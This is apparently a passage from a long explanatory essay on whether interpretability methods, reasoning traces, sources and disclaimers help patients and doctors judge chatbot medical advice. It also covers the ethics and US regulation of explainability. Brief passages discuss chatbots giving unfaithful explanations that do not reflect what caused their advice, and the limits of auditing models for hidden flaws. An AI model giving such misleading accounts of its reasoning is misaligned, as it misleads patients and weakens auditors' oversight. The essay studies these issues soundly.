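In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different way to read activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer at the current and later tokens, then average this effect over 1,000 prompts. Applying the average to the activations for a particular message gives a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to write. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

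For the woman's message, such a list might include "heart" before the chatbot had written anything. But without an extension for longer phrases, the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. The researchers call it an imperfect tool. They also found that when they suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. If the step from an aching jaw to emergency care is automatic, the word list may not show it.

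Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct them from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but the description can still include plausible details that are false.

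### What studies of medical models have found

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used these descriptions in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* to study Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 60 triage cases. While the model read the case text, the descriptions were mainly about medicine in all 60 cases. Just before it chose a multiple-choice letter, they were all mainly about the question format, with medicine usually or always a secondary subject.

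The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a model's activations. These probes had to identify the cases that could need emergency care. Their accuracy is given as an AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random emergency case above a random non-emergency case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | AUC from the case text | AUC just before the letter |
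|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The activations clearly contained information about urgency, but a probe cannot show whether the model used it. In the smallest model, intervening on units linked to the answer format changed at most two of 60 answers. The researchers do not consider the medical units a validated way to monitor a clinical system.

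Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether interventions could correct a model's mistakes on 400 cases that physicians had judged, including 144 hazards that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe of its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

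That comparison is misleading, because an AUC measures ranking and 45% is a detection rate. The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only whether a physician had written the case would reach an AUC of about 0.83. According to the paper's limitations section, a better program for reading the replies also raises the baseline detection rate to 72.9%.

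The attempts to correct the errors are more informative. The first row shows results for Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts, and the others are for Qwen:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting 20 autoencoder units to levels typical of detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
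| Shifting activations towards those of detected hazards, layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| A similar but much stronger shift, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Hazards were associated with 3,695 of the autoencoder's units, yet changing the 20 most strongly associated had no effect. So a safety auditor who saw those units active on the woman's message could not conclude that they caused the advice she received. However, this autoencoder may have been poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its units were active at once, so it did not separate the activity into a few clear concepts.

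The most recent study, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), had more success. It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had labelled with diagnosis codes, and grouped the codes into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system. In each of 11 open models, the researchers found single units that could pick out a category, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. When they applied the Qwen units to patients' questions, the units kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over chance. A unit with an AUC of 0.90 on hospital notes would therefore score about 0.68 to 0.84 on messages like the woman's.

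Vaidyanathan and colleagues then asked the models to choose the category of each summary and added the pattern for the correct category to the activations. The probability of the correct answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen family but by less than 2 points in the Gemma family. Their conclusion that all 11 models use these concepts causally is too strong, because the intervals for two Gemma models include zero, and in two models the correct pattern did no better than a random one. When three of the models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, the intervention produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct categories per 100 cases.

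The study also compared the activity of these units with the preferences of two raters, a trainee orthopaedic surgeon and a medical student. They preferred the answer with more activity in the relevant category in 56% of pairs, which could be chance. The figure was 76% in the quarter of pairs where the activity differed most. Because the study used only two raters and one specialty, this is early evidence that the activity is related to quality, and it does not show what caused any particular answer.

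### Could a patient or an auditor use this now?

None of these methods can yet give the woman a reliable explanation of the advice she received. A graph covers only one output token, but her answer contains several paragraphs, and the model's input may include long instructions and medical records. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and more time to run tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A simplified message such as "the heart attack unit was active" would be easier to read, but she could mistake it for a diagnosis.

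Outside researchers also need access to the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs, but it works on open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the woman used a closed chatbot, only its company, or someone the company gave access to, could examine it this way. A graph of a similar open model would not show what happened in the chatbot she used.

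A safety auditor with access can use these methods to look for problems, but should not take much comfort from finding none. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a particular dangerous flaw, and the method would find the flaw a quarter of the time if it existed. If the method never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of the flaw falls only to

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

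or 16%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that their method could easily miss a safety problem, so a clean result should change an auditor's mind only slightly.

A positive result gives the auditor something specific to test. If a graph of the advice the woman received shows a strong path from the company's hidden instructions and almost none from her jaw ache, the auditor can test the chatbot with and without those instructions. That would show whether the instructions affect the advice, even if the researchers had mislabelled the units.

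## Do reasons and sources help people judge the advice?

An explanation helps someone judge medical advice if it makes them more likely to follow good advice and reject bad advice. When the chatbot tells the woman with the aching jaw to seek emergency care, a good explanation would make her more likely to go. If it told her to take an antacid instead, a good explanation would help her see that the advice was unsafe. An explanation that made her believe the chatbot in both cases would raise her trust in it without helping her tell good advice from bad.

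Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong advice. Rejecting right advice is also a mistake, so an experiment has to measure both. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Suppose a persuasive explanation makes people accept 85% of the chatbot's advice instead of 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong. But if 90% of the advice is right, their share of correct decisions still rises from 66% to 78%, because they accept more advice. If only half of the advice is right, the share stays at 50%. When a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement.

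Questionnaires about trust have the same problem. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists rated whether they would re-examine an X-ray if the AI had disagreed with them. After seeing the model's full reasoning, most strongly agreed that they would. Their answers show how seriously they would take the AI, but not whether they would reach the right diagnosis.

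### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured what doctors did with different explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

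The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 had generated from the same text and images. Of these, 24 saw a short answer, 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
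|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists agreed with a right diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI (95% interval for the difference, 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also did better than the short-answer group, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors in the AI's advice.

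The figures for wrong advice do not support that conclusion very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the short answer. If the reasoning had exposed GPT-4's errors, this rate should have been lower. The rate was much higher with the list of five, but that difference may be due more to the list than to the reasoning. The rates also depend on very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the short format and four in the step-by-step format.

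Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right in that format, which could raise the accuracy of radiologists who followed its advice by up to 5 percentage points. If GPT-4 otherwise made errors on the same cases in both formats, the explanation itself would account for at least 2.2 of the 7.2 points, but a 2.2-point difference is well within the margin of error.

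To remove this difference, the researchers looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in all three formats. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. These percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right on most of them, given the high scores. The comparison could easily have missed a real benefit, particularly in spotting errors.

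Another analysis kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer (P = 0.016). But after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills instead, the difference was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). The experiment is therefore good evidence that step-by-step advice from GPT-4 was better than no AI on these cases, but weak evidence that the reasoning caused the improvement.

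The short answer also contained some explanation. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and the published example mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the signs of spread to her liver and spine before naming a cancer. So at least some of the time, the experiment compares a brief explanation with a longer one.

Radiologists given a list of five diagnoses did worst when the AI's advice was wrong, although doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. The right diagnosis was first on GPT-4's list in 13 cases and second in another three, so radiologists could often have corrected the AI by choosing the second diagnosis. They usually agreed with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering anything else. The three groups with AI rated its help about equally,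 so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem with the list.

### Well-written reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues compared formats, but explanations in the same format can also be more or less convincing. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published a study of this in *Radiology* in August 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that they first worked alone, then chose a diagnosis again with help from one of two randomly assigned AI set-ups.

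In one set-up, GPT-5 received radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The GPT-4o set-up gave the researchers many wrong suggestions to study, each with a written rationale.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a reader who would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones, better rationales would change those rates to about 16% and 42%. More expert readers were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce the same 30% to about 19%.

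In one case, the AI wrongly diagnosed synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, in a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall. She had a different tumour, which grows from the lining of the lung. The AI's rationale described a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement on the scan and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the AI correctly identified a fungal infection in a 61-year-old man with diabetes, and its rationale scored 5. Three of the five readers had been wrong at first, but all five then chose the right answer.

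These results do not prove that better writing caused readers to accept wrong suggestions. A model can more easily write a convincing rationale when the wrong diagnosis resembles the right one, and readers might have made the same mistake without the rationale. A stronger test would randomly assign readers to see the same wrong suggestion with either a good rationale or a poor one. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a well-argued suggestion is safer.

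Less expert doctors may gain more from AI on average even though wrong advice misleads them more often. In *The Expertise Paradox*, readers of brain scans each proposed three diagnoses before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the three rose from 43.2% to 62.6% for trainees in neurology and neurosurgery, and from 83.1% to 87.5% for specialists in brain imaging. The trainees had far more to gain from correct suggestions, so their larger improvement does not show that they could recognise incorrect ones.

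### Highlights on an X-ray

Feature attribution can also explain advice about an image by marking the areas that contributed most to the output. Software that outlines a suspicious area gives the doctor a similar explanation, although the outline may show only where the suspected abnormality is. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment in which 223 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice. The researchers varied whether the image had a visual annotation and whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human radiologist. About half of the physicians were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine.

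Radiologists and other doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray, according to a study in *Radiology* reported in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The marked area gives a doctor something definite to inspect, but it may also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

A highlight on an X-ray is still more useful to a doctor than a highlight on the word "jaw" would be to the woman. The doctor can examine the marked area, which he or she may not have noticed. The woman already knows that her jaw aches, and she can't learn from the highlight whether an aching jaw is dangerous.

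### What lay people do with a reasoning trace

Experiments with lay people have mostly used non-medical tasks. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

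The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The explanations were the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
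| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but about the same share of wrong ones. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but the table does not support this for traces. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group without an explanation (47.3%, against 41.9% with a trace).

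People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around 7 points. The 7-point fall in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in accepted right answers with a trace is about twice its standard error, but that standard error is too small because each person contributed several judgements.

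Which explanation is best also depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, people judged about 60% of them correctly, both with a trace and with arguments for and against. If the same acceptance rates applied to advice that was right 90% of the time, the formula above would give 72% correct decisions with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. But these percentages count every mistake equally. The woman could die if she rejects sound advice to go to hospital or accepts unsound advice to stay at home, whereas an unnecessary evening in an emergency department is a much smaller harm.

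Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the argument for the answer helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer in 83.0% of cases, and the trace in only 56.5%, although the argument was written after the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%).

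### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

The woman may have information that the chatbot lacks, such as a tooth that broke last week. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how well people use such information when they can see an AI's reasoning. The 752 participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates, using ratings for education and experience. For the last 20 candidates they also saw a rating for personality, which mattered more to the hiring decision than either of the others. The AI never saw that rating, and the researchers told the participants so.

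Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. When they had the personality rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning shown, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning led participants to use less of their own knowledge.

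The effect was small, and part of it may be due to a higher starting point. In the first half, when participants had no extra information, seeing the reasoning slightly improved their accuracy because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. That left less improvement to measure in the second half. The rise in agreement with the AI is more direct evidence, since participants knew exactly what information the AI was missing and still followed it more often when they could see its reasoning.

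Making an independent decision first did not prevent this. RT Medical recommends that doctors record their own hypothesis before consulting a model, so that its answer does not influence them too early. However, in research cited by Spitzer and colleagues, diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Both could be right if early advice influences doctors more, whether or not it is correct. The best order would then depend on whether the doctor or the AI is more likely to be right.

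### Errors that readers miss

To use an explanation as a check, readers have to notice when something is wrong with it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. This was not a medical task either. Each of 800 people read one explanation and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error:

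| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A key step or fact left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers missed most omissions and trusted incomplete explanations nearly as much as complete ones. Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" made them less likely to notice errors but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the system. Researchers who only surveyed trust would therefore have missed the effect of wording. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors.

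Omissions are likely to matter in the woman's case. If the chatbot explained that nausea is common with indigestion and ignored her breathlessness, every sentence could be true. A careful reader could find the omissions in this experiment by comparing the explanation with the picture and text, but she would have no such way to notice that an explanation had left out a hidden instruction. In a 2024 study that Palod and colleagues cite, users who saw each response on its own rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

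### Sources, and explaining how chatbots work

Some evidence suggests that sources help people reject wrong answers. In a 2025 study summarised by Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer general-knowledge questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The result for sources is encouraging because, if they merely persuaded people, they would have increased reliance on incorrect answers too.

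It may not carry over fully to medical advice. Someone who asks which of two rivers is longer can find the answer in one line of a source, but the woman would have to judge whether a guideline fits her symptoms. If the chatbot had cited an accurate page in support of bad advice, checking the link could make her more confident in that advice.

A company might instead explain how chatbots work in general and hope that users become suitably cautious. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this for health information with 500 US adults in five groups. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other four saw a series of cards about the risks of chatbots, either in general or specifically for health. Two of these four also saw cards about how the models work, including how a model generates text from probabilities and why its statements are hard to trace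 to a source. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

The risk cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Adding an explanation of how the models work showed no sign of affecting how confident people felt about deciding when to use a chatbot (p = 0.773). It had no significant effect on trust either (p = 0.071), but a small effect is possible because that result was close to the usual threshold and a supplementary test gave a p-value just below it.

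Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people could reject bad advice. Lower trust would protect a woman whose chatbot tells her to take an antacid for a possible heart attack, but it could lead her to ignore correct advice to go to hospital. The cards also did not explain any particular answer, and a person can understand that a chatbot predicts one token after another without knowing whether a specific piece of advice is sound.

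### Why can a doctor use an unfaithful explanation when a patient often can't?

A doctor can check an explanation's claims about the patient whether or not those claims influenced the model's answer. One case in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment was a 59-year-old woman with masses in her liver and in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could look for the masses on the scans and consider whether they fit that diagnosis. The answer also had a heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description said only that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, and gave no result. A reader could reject the claim of confirmation and still accept the diagnosis on the other evidence.

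None of this requires the explanation to be faithful. If GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis in some other way and mentioned the liver masses only afterwards, the masses would still be evidence of cancer that had spread. The explanation would still have directed the radiologist to a relevant finding, as a colleague's comment might. But the radiologist could not use it to predict how GPT-4 would respond to the next patient.

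How much explanations help depends on how well the reader can spot a bad one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong. A doctor reads the explanations and rejects the advice when she finds a serious flaw, which leads her to reject 12 of the wrong pieces and, mistakenly, 8 of the right ones. Of the 80 she accepts, 8 are wrong, or 10%. A patient who also rejects 8 of the right ones but catches only 3 of the wrong ones accepts 89, of which 17 are wrong, or 19%, barely better than the 20% from accepting everything.

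Expertise doesn't always protect a doctor, because an accurate explanation can still support the wrong conclusion. The lump in the Korean study may well have had every feature the AI described, but the readers needed to know whether those features distinguished a sarcoma from the tumour the patient actually had. An explanation would be easier to check if it named the most likely alternative and the finding that best distinguishes it from the AI's diagnosis. This is more than the list of five provided. That format gave alternatives and reasons, but many radiologists still followed a wrong first choice.

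The woman can usually check what the explanation assumes about her, such as that she grinds her teeth, but not its medical claims, such as that diabetes makes an unusual heart attack more likely. The explanation should probably state those assumptions first, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that she might not fully use her own knowledge after reading convincing reasoning.

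## What explanation are patients and doctors owed?

Readers often accept a well-argued explanation of wrong advice, so an explanation alone does not protect the woman with the aching jaw. A company could conclude that it owes her only accurate advice. Philosophers, doctors and lawmakers have debated whether accurate advice is enough, but mostly for other medical software, such as programs that read scans or predict a patient's risk.

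### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients benefit justifies these prescriptions. Some philosophers argue that the same standard should apply to medical AI, so that doctors have good reason to use a program if careful tests show that its advice is more accurate than the alternatives, even if nobody can explain how the program arrives at it.

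Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. A hospital that insists on explainable software could likewise harm patients if the explainable program is less accurate. Suppose an opaque program misses 4% of heart attacks and a simple score that anyone can check by hand misses 8%. For every 1,000 patients with heart attacks, a hospital using the score would miss 40 more.

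Human judgement is not fully transparent either. An experienced doctor may order an ECG within a minute of meeting the woman, and the reasons he writes down afterwards may not be what prompted him. On this view, it would be unfair to demand more of software.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops the argument into an account, called computational reliabilism, of when people are justified in believing a program's output. On this account, hospital staff can believe the dose that a chemotherapy program recommends if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they can follow its calculations. Developers can show that it does by comparing its results with known answers and experimental data, and by checking that the results do not depend on quirks of the model. The program's record of past successes and failures and the judgement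 of experts also count as evidence.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods can replace this evidence. A program that draws a heatmap to show what another program relied on may itself be opaque, so the doctor needs a reason to trust the heatmap too. This is a good argument against taking a heatmap, or a chatbot's stated reasons, on trust. It is weaker against experiments, because someone who deletes two symptoms from a message and counts how many replies still recommend emergency care can observe the effect without relying on a second opaque program. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more sign of reliability, but not as a sufficient one.

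*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar practical conclusion. It describes how explanation techniques fail and how this causes problems for decisions about individual patients. Until suitable methods exist, it recommends rigorous internal and external testing and warns against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI against such criticisms.

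### What accuracy leaves undecided

Even a perfectly reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and want to put safety first, but they weigh the risks differently. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies trusting a result but does not, by itself, justify acting on it. In a reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

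A patient's values matter for the same reason. A program that ranks cancer treatments by survival time may put a harsh treatment first, even for a patient who would rather live fewer months with less suffering. Durán and Jongsma argue that the program's opacity does not cause this problem. The patient needs a choice of treatments, information about their risks and side effects, and a conversation with a doctor who can explain what each option would mean for her. She also needs to know that the program ranks by survival, but not how it produced the ranking.

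Informed consent requires much the same information. Before a patient agrees to a treatment, the doctor should explain its purpose, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Patients can give valid consent to lithium although nobody can tell them exactly how it works. If a hospital doctor proposes a procedure to look for blocked arteries in the woman's heart, he needs to justify it by telling her why he suspects a blockage and what the procedure could do to her. An account of what caused a chatbot to send her to hospital would add little.

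She has more reason to ask for the cause if someone uses a program's output against her. Suppose a clinic's software refuses her an urgent appointment because her record wrongly contains another patient's normal heart scan. The clinic could justify the refusal by saying, truthfully, that most people with jaw pain have a dental problem, but that would not help her find the mistake. To contest the refusal effectively, she needs to know that the software used the scan.

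A good justification can also hide discrimination. In tests of demographic labels, models recommended mental health assessment more often for patients described as LGBTQIA+. A hospital can nearly always think of a respectable reason for such an assessment, so only evidence about what changed the recommendation would reveal the discrimination. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* examines explainability against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Respecting a patient's autonomy mostly requires a justification for the advice, but justice sometimes requires knowing what caused it.

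### The case that the tests missed

Explanations can also reveal dangers that measuring a program's accuracy does not. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The prediction was accurate for patients who got that treatment, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct.

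Defenders of accuracy reply that the network was trained to predict who dies under the usual care, and it did. Deciding who can safely go home is a different question, and a test designed for that decision would have exposed the danger. They are right, but somebody has to suspect the danger before designing such a test, and inspecting a model can raise that suspicion.

An overall accuracy figure is particularly bad at showing errors in small groups. Suppose a company tests a triage chatbot on 1,000 cases, and it is right in 98% of the 980 ordinary ones. The other 20 patients have heart attacks without chest pain, and it is right in only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is

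0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.972

or 97.2%, less than a point below the figure for ordinary cases. The woman might belong to the small group. A doctor who read "no chest pain, so a heart problem is unlikely" in the chatbot's explanation could catch the mistake, whether or not that sentence correctly reported what caused the advice.

Doctors also have to answer for their decisions. Some ethicists worry that nobody can hold doctors responsible for following a program they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already use MRI scanners they cannot fully explain, and remain responsible for using them properly. The comparison is fair as long as the doctor knows what the program is good at and when it tends to fail. The doctor therefore needs evidence of how well the program performs on patients like the one being treated, and enough information to question a particular result.

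### Is a chatbot enough like a drug?

A drug trial tests one substance, at set doses, in a defined group of patients with a particular condition. Philosophers who would accept opaque AI because it is accurate usually set a similar limit, that people should use a program only for tasks on which it has passed tests. A program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina can meet that requirement, but a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily do so because the user chooses the task. The woman asks about her jaw, the next person asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before dental surgery, and another describes a baby's rash.

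A chatbot that missed 1% of possible heart attacks would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 of 300 independent test cases right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, at least for messages like those it tested. Covering 1,000 medical problems to that standard would take 300,000 cases, each with an answer that doctors have agreed on. Even then, the results might not hold for patients who describe the same problems in different words, because studies of tone and typos have found that wording affects the advice.

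A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot or change its hidden instructions overnight. After an update, part of the chatbot's record of success comes from a different system. Mesinovic and colleagues expect such updates to complicate the regulation of language models, as they already have for AI in radiology, where changes to a product can require an approval process similar to the original one.

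Chatbots are easier to retest than drugs. A company can run the same 300,000 cases on a new version within days, while a changed drug might need a new trial with real patients. But reused cases become a weaker test if developers adjust the model to do well on them. The company may also never find out what happened to the people who followed the advice.

Performance can also differ between places. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A chatbot with users in many countries is used in far more varied settings.

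The drug comparison therefore supports using a chatbot for a narrow task on which somebody has thoroughly tested the version people will use. It gives much weaker support for relying on accuracy alone for any question a patient might ask. The weaker the evidence from testing, the more the woman needs reasons that she or a doctor can check, but her need for reasons does not give anyone a way to find the cause of the advice. Mesinovic and colleagues propose that software that triages patients on its own should offer "full transparency, auditability, and dynamic risk explanation". If full transparency includes the cause of each answer, current methods cannot provide it for a large language model.

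### US law: can a professional review the basis?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To be exempt, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces.
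- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA may require its maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to explain their software's advice, since software may avoid regulation as a device if doctors can review the basis for its advice, but it does not give every doctor a right to an explanation.

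The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version published on 6 January. It is not binding, and companies may meet the conditions in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, which professionals and patients it is for, and what medical information it needs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected information.

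Most of this is general description that would be the same for every patient, and the rest is closer to justification. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests treatments for a patient with kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines. If the program works by applying those criteria, the match is also the cause of the recommendation, as with the chest pain score at the clinic. A language model could display the same match after choosing the treatment in some other way. The FDA notes that developers may need to do usability testing. This could show whether doctors understand the stated basis for a recommendation, but not whether the software used it.

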